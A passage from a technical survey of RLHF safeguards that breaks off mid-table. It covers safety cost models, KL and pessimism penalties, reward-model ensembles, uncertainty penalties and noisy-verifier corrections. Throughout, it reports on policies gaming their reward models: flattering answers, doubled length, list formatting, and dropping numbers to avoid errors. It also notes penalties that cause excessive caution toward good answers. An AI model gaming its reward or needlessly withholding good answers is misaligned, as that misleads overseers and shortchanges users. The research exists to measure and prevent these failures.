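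The cost model distinguished harmful from harmless answers with 95.62% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Accuracy doesn't show whether the multiplier was too high or too low, since that depends on whether the errors cancel out in the average. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found errors in both directions. The cost model gave a clearly unsafe score to an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because of its keywords, and it could miss harmful answers that avoided such words. They also trace some false alarms to the model's training. Five answers to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a harmless answer into the unsafe range just because another answer is safer.

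Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the problem with averages "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the limit even though half its answers are unsafe. They tested a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer.

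Their alternative, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero, so a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. Its multiplier never falls but has an upper limit. The next table compares the methods on Alpaca-7B, which Dai and colleagues also used.

| Training | Average cost | Safe answers according to the cost model | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
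| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

With Safe RLHF, the average cost was far below the limit of zero, yet the same cost model rated more than 9% of the answers unsafe. GPT-4 rated nearly half unsafe, but most of the prompts it judged came from other datasets, so the last two columns are not directly comparable. RePO did better on both measures and was slightly more helpful than the original model. However, it still depends on the cost model's score for each answer, so a harmful answer with a negative score gets no penalty, however high the multiplier.

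Pandit and colleagues use a fixed multiplier, λ, that applies only when the estimated average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that the excess is at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With rewards between 0 and 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 requires λ to be at least 1,000. In practice they use a moderate value, which makes the guarantee much weaker. With λ = 10, the guarantee would allow an excess of 1, which rules nothing out because their cost scores run from 0 to 1. Human raters preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, but they had also replaced the cost model, so the result doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed. In the worked example, this penalty would be zero from the start because the estimated cost is below the limit.

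Some newer methods change the rule so that the multiplier can't reach zero. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that process images and text, updates the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλC,

where α is a step size and C is the estimated cost relative to the limit. Because λ also appears in the step, a small multiplier changes very slowly. With the same excess cost, rising from 0.01 to 1 takes about 99 times as many updates as rising from 0.5 to 1. A safeguard that has almost vanished because of an outdated estimate would therefore take a long time to return, even after someone corrected the estimate. Other work changes the limit itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes methods that require high confidence in meeting the limit, or that constrain the whole distribution of costs.

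### Holding a distance constant

Developers can also use feedback to adjust β, the strength of the KL penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β to reach a target distance:

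e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

β ← β(1 + 0.1e).

Suppose the target is 8 nats, the unit of KL distance with natural logarithms. If the measured distance is 12, the relative error is 0.5, which the rule cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. If the measured distance is 4, β falls by 2% per update.

This controller can estimate the distance between the two models well without a judge, because the code has the probabilities that both give to each sampled text. But the distance doesn't show whether the policy has improved. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this using a sentiment classifier in place of human raters, so the true reward was known. All the runs they compared targeted 8 nats, but the policies needed reward models trained on 20,000 to 60,000 labels to come close to a policy trained directly on the true reward.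 Two policies at the same distance can therefore differ in quality because one was trained with a worse reward model.

The rule sets a target as well as a limit. If the policy has made all the improvements that the reward model can reliably identify and is only 5 nats away, β keeps falling until the policy moves further. Most of any further gain may come from the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues' result on dataset size also suggests caution, because a fixed target doesn't depend on how much data the reward model had. The target is also an average over prompts, so a policy could average 8 nats by moving 80 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the rest.

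Updating the reward model addresses quality more directly. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts and collected new human comparisons for its reward model throughout training. Raters preferred this policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's outputs. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a positive tone, the new data made no clear difference.

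Later OpenAI projects tuned β by hand. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) chose it "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a distance that seemed reasonable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were best with β at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 or 2. These ratings measured quality, which a controller can't measure if it only tracks distance.

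### Pessimism learned from the critic's errors

Off-policy reinforcement learning uses another penalty that can tune itself. A critic is a network that predicts Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. Training moves this prediction toward the target

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is a discount factor, often 0.99. The target minus the prediction is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Because the policy prefers actions that the critic rates highly, it tends to choose overrated ones. The overestimate enters the target and spreads to earlier states.

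A common remedy trains two critics and uses the lower prediction, which equals their average minus half the gap between them. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, make the strength of this penalty adjustable. They subtract β times the average gap between the critics, so β = 0.5 with two critics gives the usual remedy. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Their method, dual TD-learning, sets β in three steps:

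1. For each stored action, compute the target with the current penalty.
2. Subtract the critic's prediction for that action, and average the differences over a batch.
3. Raise β if the average is positive, and lower it if it is negative.

Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99, the critics' average prediction for the next step is 102, and their predictions differ by 4. With β = 0.5, the penalized value is 100 and the target is 1 + 99 = 100. If the critic predicts 98 for the stored action, the estimated bias (target minus prediction) is +2, so β rises. If the critic is right on average about stored actions, this difference measures how much the target overstates the value of the policy's new choices. That assumption may hold because the policy did not select the stored actions to exploit the critic's current errors.

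Under fixed penalties, the critic's bias varied between tasks, stages of training and even random seeds, but the learned penalty kept it much closer to zero. After 100,000 steps on Humanoid, a simulated walking task, the new method scored 5,155, compared with 1,460 for the best of three rival methods. On an easier running task, it led by only 9,685 to 9,501. The rivals also differed in other ways, so a fairer test changes only the penalty. In that test, learning β beat fixing it at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 on all three tasks tried.

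Cetin and Celiktutan then fixed β at the values learned in their best runs: 0.86 for Humanoid, 0.53 for a four-legged robot and 0.34 for a two-legged walker. On Humanoid and the walker, the fixed penalty came close to the learned one in final performance, although the learned penalty still did best overall. As with loss weights, much of the benefit came from finding a good value for each task, and a smaller part from changing it during training.

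### Using a critic to correct itself

Dual TD-learning estimates the target's bias by comparing it with the critic's predictions, but the critic learns those predictions from the same target. Suppose the policy's choices add an overestimate of 1 at every step, and the penalty doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.99, the overestimate in the critic builds up to 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …, which is 99. Once the critic has fully learned these targets, its predictions match them on average, so the estimated bias is zero and β stops changing. The penalty therefore has to adjust before the critic learns the overestimate.

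Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that their assumption of an unbiased critic may fail and that bias in the targets can carry over to the critic. They also found that β adapts slowly. From a poor starting value, it often failed to settle within the experiment, and training worked better when β started near its eventual range. They argue that new overestimation first appears as a difference between the policy's choices and stored actions, which pushes β in the right direction. The low bias they measured against real returns supports this for their simulated tasks, but doesn't guarantee it in settings where the critic learns faster relative to β.

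Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, argue that tuning the penalty on the critic's own training data risks overfitting. They use a small share of experience only to set β, and never train the critic or policy on it. Across 20 simulated tasks with ten runs each, this gave the lowest critic error of the methods they compared and better performance. The disadvantage of training on less data shrank as training went on. But the same critic evaluates the reserved experience. In the example with an overestimate of 99, a critic that had learned the biased targets equally well everywhere would also show no average error on the reserved data.

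Using real returns to adjust the penalty avoids this circularity. An earlier method, Tactical Optimism and Pessimism, chooses between penalty levels based on whether the policy's latest episode earned more reward than the one before. Cetin and Celiktutan tested this rule in their own system on three tasks with camera images. It averaged 583 points out of 1,000, compared with 635 for dual TD-learning and 545 for the original system with a fixed penalty. Returns provide only one noisy measurement per episode, while TD errors are available at every update. A system could use TD errors to make quick adjustments and real returns to check whether those adjustments had drifted. Cetin and Celiktutan already compared the critic's predictions with real returns every 1,000 steps, but only to evaluate the method, not to adjust β.

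## Experiments: penalizing rewards that look uncertain

Developers of language models use a penalty similar to the one for disagreeing critics. They train several reward models and lower an answer's reward when the models disagree about it, so the policy gains less from exploiting a flaw in one of them. This works only if the models disagree about the answers they misjudge, and experiments since 2022 have produced mixed results on how often that happens.

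### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores of several reward models into one reward:

- The mean is the average of the scores.
- The minimum, or worst-case optimization, is the lowest score.
- The variance rule, or uncertainty-weighted optimization, is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

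Suppose five models score a flattering answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, and all score a plain answer 6. The flattering answer has a mean of 7 and a variance of 4. It wins under the mean, loses under the minimum, and loses under the variance rule if λ is above 0.25. If the fifth model had the same flaw as the others and also gave an 8, the flattering answer would win under all three rules.

### One formula behind the rules

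Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula. They replace the single reward for an answer with a probability distribution p over possible rewards, which an ensemble can approximate. An imagined adversary may swap p for a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them, a measure of how far Q departs from p. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

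r̃ = min over Q of [E_Q(r) + β KL(Q‖p)] = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

where E_p is the average over p. The minimum occurs when Q multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β), so low rewards gain weight.

To recover the variance rule, write r = μ + d, where μ is the mean and d has mean zero and variance σ². The formula becomes

r̃ = μ − β log E[exp(−d/β)].

If β is large, exp(−d/β) is close to 1 − d/β + d²/(2β²). The middle term averages to zero, which leaves the logarithm of 1 + σ²/(2β²). Since log(1 + x) is close to x for small x,

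r̃ ≈ μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact if p is normal. The penalty vanishes as β grows, leaving only the mean, and the exact formula approaches the minimum as β shrinks toward zero. The next table applies both versions to the scores 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3.

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.78 | 6.80 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 3.32 | −3.00 |

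At β = 0.2, the variance rule gives a reward six points below the lowest of the five models' scores, so no reweighting of those scores could justify it.

By default, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, which avoids tuning λ, but they note that the two can differ. With a KL penalty of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in many of their runs, the default is λ = 50. Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5 when choosing the best of many answers. Those tests had no KL penalty, so the two values aren't directly comparable, but a hundredfold gap is a reason to check the default before relying on it. The exact formula never gives a score more than β log k above the lowest of k scores. With five models and β = 0.01, that is 0.016 points, so the exact version of the default gives practically the lowest score.

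The mathematics alone doesn't determine whether uncertainty should lower a reward. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, which treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averages it over p. To second order this gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the reward. The case for lowering the reward comes from outside the formula, since a policy under optimization tends to find the answers that its reward models overrate.

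### What each rule assumes

Using the mean assumes that the models' errors are noise that will cancel out. Hahami and colleagues consider the mean adequate when the KL penalty is strong, because every version of their formula then gives nearly the same result.

Taking the minimum score works only if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. It ignores all the other scores, so a single badly trained model can give a good answer a low reward. The penalty also grows with the size of the ensemble, even when the uncertainty stays the same. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 25 is 1.97 below.

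The variance rule assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed and that λ fits their scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues estimate its typical relative error as √(2/(K − 1)) for K models, or 71% for five. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take 201 models.

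No rule can correct an error that all the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under the mean rule, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward model that the training process produces. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If that average model is biased, adding models brings the policy closer to the biased target. Optimization then magnifies the bias, because the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's reward. Overrating an answer by 2 points makes it 7.4 times as likely relative to the others at β = 1, and 55 times as likely at β = 0.5.

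The guarantee is also loose when optimization is strong. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the worst-case constant in the bound is about five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test ensembles. In their experiments, the usual training methods produced policies well below the best one the theory describes.

### An early negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement among ensemble members tracks error. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people prefer, starting every member from the same pretrained language model. To have a known truth to measure error against, they first trained another reward model on the full set of human comparisons, then trained the ensembles on labels drawn from its predictions.

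The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement among members explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. However, the reward models' average predictions were well calibrated in a separate test against human labels.

Gleave and Irving also used disagreement within the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for training, on the theory that the most disputed ones would improve the model most. The resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. They made all these measurements on existing summaries and didn't train a policy to exploit the reward models.

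### Two positive results

Coste and colleagues did optimize against the ensemble. They followed a design by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human raters. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained reward models of between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels, in some runs flipping 25% of them to imitate the disagreement between human raters. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could use its scores to see when the policy stopped improving.

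The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of five reward models ended up to about 30% better than a single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% better when some were flipped. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance rule, but it eventually did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

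They also trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the policy in small steps. The minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also took a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a KL penalty of 0.2, and the policy lost much of its gold score. Here the uncertainty penalty left the policy freer to explore, since it replaced a much stronger KL penalty, which restricts every kind of change.

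Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reduced the number of parameters trained for the ensemble by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them, here 1% to 5% of the parameters. Members that share so many weights tend to be alike, so they added a term to the loss that pushes the members' matrices apart. They also subtracted a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the reward. On a summarization task with a gold model of 6 billion parameters, training on the ensemble's mean alone led to clear overoptimization, but with the penalty the gold score no longer fell.

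The penalty also lowered the policy's scores from its own reward models. Zhai and colleagues think this is because the penalty discourages unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad. They list excessive caution toward good answers near the training data as a limitation. Their results don't separate the effect of losing good answers from the effect of avoiding bad ones, but the higher gold score shows that the penalty helped overall on this task.

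Zhai and colleagues' evidence on calibration is harder to interpret. On held-out comparisons, the calibration error was 0.485 for a single summarization reward model and 0.481 for the diverse ensemble. These values are oddly high, since a model that always reported 50% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have an error of only 0.20 on the usual scale. If they grouped comparisons by the preferred answer's score minus the other's, the predictions in each group would be all right or all wrong, which would explain the high values.

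They also tracked uncertainty on policies' outputs during training. The ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly and then leveled off, so it barely distinguished good answers from those of an overoptimized policy. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose more steadily. A steadier rise is useful for detecting drift, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainty matched the size of the error.

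### Flaws that every member rewards

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the experiment that Gleave and Irving had suggested. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The five members of an ensemble could therefore all come from one pretrained model or each come from a different one.

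On held-out data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Their similar accuracy did not predict how much more they would differ under optimization. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. During reinforcement learning against one reward model, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs also increasingly diverged, especially under a weak KL penalty.

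Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries, a larger judge rated the chosen summary above the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with ensembles that shared pretraining, and 90% with ensembles that had separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with separate pretraining also showed the least overoptimization.

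But Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the policies' outputs that these ensembles did not prevent:

- An assistant trained for helpfulness put about half its answers in list form, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length.
- The longest sequence that those summaries had in common with the original post also doubled.
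- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, which avoids some mistakes by saying less.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, and policies trained on individual members changed in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. A variance penalty would be small for such answers even when the policy had changed a lot.

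### How the results fit together

The gold judge is one reason for the different conclusions. In Coste and colleagues' design, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. If people overrate long answers and the gold model has learned to do the same, a small reward model that also overrates them makes no error in the experiment. The flipped labels were random, so they didn't favor any kind of answer, whereas human raters' mistakes often do. The design is good for studying how well small models copy a large one, but it hides flaws that both inherit from people.

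Zhai and colleagues also replaced the human labels with the gold model's for summarization, but not for question answering, their second task. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels and used two judges, one trained on the same preferences as the reward models and one not trained on them. The second judge detected more overoptimization, so a judge that shares training data with the reward models can make a safeguard look better than it is.

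The amount of optimization also differed. Choosing the best of 12,500 answers moves the output distribution at most about 8.4 nats from the original model, while PPO runs in the same experiments went beyond 100. The penalties eliminated overoptimization when choosing the best answer, but PPO also required a KL penalty. This fits the idea that a policy first exploits the flaws of individual reward models and, once those are exhausted, the flaws they share, though the two methods differ in more than distance.

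Some of the benefit also comes from averaging and doesn't depend on the uncertainty estimate. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, all three rules helped when labels were clean, and the cautious ones did clearly better than the mean mainly when labels were noisy. An ensemble can therefore improve training even if disagreement among its members is a poor guide to error.

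Disagreement explains only 13% of the variation in error, which makes it harder to see why a penalty based on it would work. The penalty may work because it has to catch only the few answers that optimization would select. If individual errors are sometimes extreme, a very high average often comes from one ensemble member's extremely high score, which also makes the variance large. This would not happen with normally distributed errors, whose spread is unrelated to their average. None of these experiments measured which case applies.

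### Measuring unfamiliarity instead of disagreement

Another approach estimates how unusual an answer is, so it can flag an answer even when all the reward models would agree. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it to best-of-n sampling with a single reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's predictions are worse on unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward.

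They trained this network only on answers to school mathematics questions (GSM8K), then tested it on GSM8K, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the best accuracy reached with any number of answers per question, then the accuracy with 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
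| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, using the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model. The reward model's scores evidently did harm there, and the combination still gave them too much weight. A penalty strength that suits one task can therefore be far too low for another.

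Accuracy also depended on what the small network predicted. With 512 answers on GSM8K and the same penalty strength, accuracy was 81.0% when the network predicted the reward model's features and 74.9% when it predicted a random network's outputs. These tests measure the accuracy of the selected answers, not whether the penalty matches the reward model's error. The answers also came from a fixed model, so the tests don't show how a policy would adapt to the penalty during training. A correct solution would receive the same penalty as an exploit that looks equally unusual, which could discourage a policy from learning new methods.

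### Which design choices affect calibration

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Two are ensembles, one of 20 small networks on top of a shared language model and one of eight LoRA adapters. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one model 20 times, each time switching off a different random subset of its final features. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, uses a Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible weights of the last layer as normally distributed around the best-fitting ones.

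For an answer with feature vector z, the Bayesian head estimates the uncertainty as

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers in each training comparison, I is the identity matrix, and λ is now the strength of regularization. The uncertainty is large in directions in which the training pairs hardly differed. It doesn't depend on who won a comparison, since swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves H unchanged. If someone reversed every label, the head would learn the opposite preferences with exactly the same uncertainty. It measures a lack of comparisons and can't detect systematic mistakes in them.

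The starting model and its size mattered most. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons than when it was a general-purpose model. The LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adapt the language model, depended less on the starting model. The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training datasets. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

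Calibration was similar across methods. Stated preference probabilities were usually within 10 percentage points of the observed ones on average, and the errors of the upper and lower confidence bounds were usually below 4 points. The bound errors count only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would have no error. The paper therefore also ranks models by how often they are confident and right compared with confident and wrong.

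Two technical choices affect whether the uncertainty estimates are meaningful. The first is whether to keep scores centered on zero. The usual training loss depends only on differences between scores, so one member of the ensemble can add 5 points to every answer to a prompt without changing any preference. The ensemble would then have a large standard deviation without any real disagreement. An extra loss term that centers the scores, which Eisenstein and colleagues also used, prevents this. The second choice is the multiplier that sets the width of the bounds, which is 2 for the small networks and dropout in the comparison but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Raw uncertainties from different methods are therefore not interchangeable, and a penalty tuned for one method could be several times too strong or too weak for another.

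All these results come from RewardBench, a held-out set of preference comparisons. It differs from the training data, so it tests some generalization, but none of its answers came from a policy optimized against these reward models. The study deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning to isolate the quality of the estimates, so it does not measure lost exploration. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models agreed on held-out data but diverged under optimization, so good results on such a benchmark may not last through training.

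### Reward distributions and discounts

Hahami and colleagues' work is purely theoretical, so they report no results on calibration or reduced exploration. They do require calibration before using their formula. Standard reward model training records only which answer the rater preferred, so it treats a rater who was 51% sure the same as one who was 99% sure. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping those confidence levels as labels and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the label.

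Probabilistic reward models predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score. One example, the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (Sun et al., 2025), penalizes the policy for uncertain rewards. Noise in the scores pulls preference probabilities toward 50%. If one answer leads by 2 points, the usual formula gives it an 88% chance of winning, but if the difference has a noise variance of 4, the chance falls to about 77%. A noise-free lead of 1.2 points would give the same 77%, so the model has to compare many pairs to distinguish a small lead from a larger, noisy one.

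In this approach, the variance represents disagreement about what people prefer, which more data wouldn't remove. Penalizing it steers a policy away from contested answers, but not necessarily from unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores wrongly. *RewardUQ* leaves these models out of its comparison, so its calibration results don't carry over to them. It also gives no evidence on whether penalizing their variance discourages useful exploration.

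*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines both kinds of uncertainty by reducing the influence of a reward when an ensemble of value networks disagrees or when annotators' ratings vary. In tests on small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. Safety violations stayed near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the annotations. Unlike *RewardUQ*, the paper tests how trained policies behave, but counting hacking incidents does not measure calibration. Singha reports competitive performance when the reward was correct, which suggests that lost exploration did little harm on these tasks.

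The method assumes that the expected size of a reward's error stays below a limit that rises with the two uncertainties. Shared errors break this assumption, because the networks and annotators can all agree on a reward that is far too high. The experiments also used synthetic annotators that disagree because of random noise, a kind of error the method can detect.

Multiplicative discounting carries another risk because it also shrinks penalties. A factor of 0.2 turns an uncertain reward of 10 into 2, but it also turns an uncertain collision penalty of −10 into −2. The discount is a safeguard only if it leaves negative rewards unchanged.

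## Experiments: correcting rewards for estimated verifier mistakes

An uncertainty penalty lowers individual rewards that look doubtful. A verifier only marks answers right or wrong, so developers can instead measure its error rates and adjust all its marks for them. The adjustment is correct on average if the mistakes are random and the measured rates are accurate. But the rates don't identify which marks are wrong, and experiments show that this matters a great deal.

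### How random mistakes shrink the signal

A false negative is a right answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. For false positives, Gupta and Joshi cite judge models that approved a response consisting only of a colon.

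Let FN be the share of right answers that the verifier rejects, and FP the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FN − FP,

which equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, its average reward is FP + Jp. Subtracting this average leaves a right answer with an expected advantage of J(1 − p) and a wrong one with −Jp. With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − p and −p. Random mistakes therefore multiply every expected advantage by J, and the direction of learning stays the same as long as J is positive.

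This is the whole effect in Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group's mean reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, and the mistakes change that too.

### Two corrections

The backward correction replaces each mark with a number that equals the true reward on average. Subtracting FP brings the average for wrong answers to 0, and dividing by J then brings the average for right answers to 1:

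corrected reward = (r − FP) / J,

where r is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. With FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.1, J is 0.7, so an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0. El Mansouri and colleagues took this formula from earlier work on noisy labels. It doesn't make any single mark more accurate, and it amplifies noise when J is small. At J = 0.1, accepted and rejected answers differ by 10 points instead of 1.

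The forward correction needs only FN. In its basic form, it gives accepted answers the weight FN and rejected ones FN − 1. Right answers then have an average weight of (1 − FN)FN + FN(FN − 1) = 0, and wrong ones average −J. The policy moves away from wrong answers, J times as fast as with clean rewards. Nothing is divided by J, so the weights stay small even for a poor verifier. The two weights differ by 1, as the raw rewards do, so subtracting the group mean would undo the correction. Gupta and Joshi note that group normalization would cancel these corrections, so they have to be applied after it.

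Cai and colleagues estimate FN during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues send about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier model. This method produced the improvement from 20.4 to 31.2 described earlier. Unlike a single calibration before training, an estimate made during the run can be updated as the policy's answers change.

The estimate depends on how accurate the second verifier is. Suppose the checker correctly accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, wrongly rejects 100 and correctly rejects 300. The true FN is then 100/700, or 14%. In the same line of work, a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500. A second verifier with those error rates would count about 185 of the 400 rejected answers as correct and estimate FN at 24%.

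### What one pair of rates can change

El Mansouri and colleagues use one FP and one FN for all prompts. In a group with mean reward m, the corrected advantage is

(r − FP)/J − (m − FP)/J = (r − m)/J.

FP cancels out, leaving the uncorrected advantage divided by a constant, so the correction can't change which answers training favors or how much one prompt counts relative to another. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate.

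With a KL penalty, dividing the reward term by J is equivalent to multiplying the penalty's strength β by J and the whole update by 1/J. Popular optimizers such as AdamW largely compensate for a constant change in gradient size, so the main effect that remains is a weaker KL penalty. At J = 0.5, a β of 0.01 acts like one of 0.005.

A moderately wrong estimate of J therefore does little harm. If the true J is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.5, the rewards are 20% too strong relative to the KL penalty, and few developers would notice an error of that size in a hand-tuned β. The danger is an estimate with the wrong sign. Suppose FP is 0.5 and FN is 0.4, so J is 0.1, but the estimates are 0.55 and 0.5. These sum to more than 1, so the estimated J is −0.05. Every advantage is then multiplied by −20, and the policy learns to prefer wrong answers.

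If J really is negative, a correct negative estimate restores the right direction of the training signal. When J is near zero, a small calibration error can give the estimate the wrong sign and train the model in the wrong direction, so a developer should not apply the correction unless the estimate is clearly positive or clearly negative.

### A test with calibrated reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction with public reward models, treating a positive score as acceptance. They set aside 20% of GSM8K, about 1,494 problems, for calibration. They left half of the answers correct and changed numbers in the other half to make them wrong. For code, they inserted bugs into programs from APPS, a set of programming problems.

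With m right answers and m wrong ones, their 95% confidence bound on the error in J is √(2 log 80 / m). For m = 747, the bound is 0.108. The next table shows the bound as a percentage of J. The figure for code comes from applying the same formula with m = 445.

| Reward model | FP | FN | J | Rewards multiplied by | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 1.7 | 18% |
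| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 2.2 | 24% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 4.2 | 59% |

With only 100 answers of each kind, the bound would be 0.30. This is larger than the code model's J, so even the sign of J would be uncertain.

These bounds account only for sampling error. An answer with one altered number may be easier to reject than the policy's own mistake, which comes with reasoning that leads to it. If AceMath accepted 20% of the policy's own wrong answers instead of 2%, J would be 0.41, well outside the bound around 0.59. The calibration also can't measure how the rates change as the policy learns.

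They then trained two small language models with Dr. GRPO, with the following accuracy on GSM8K.

| Reward model | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
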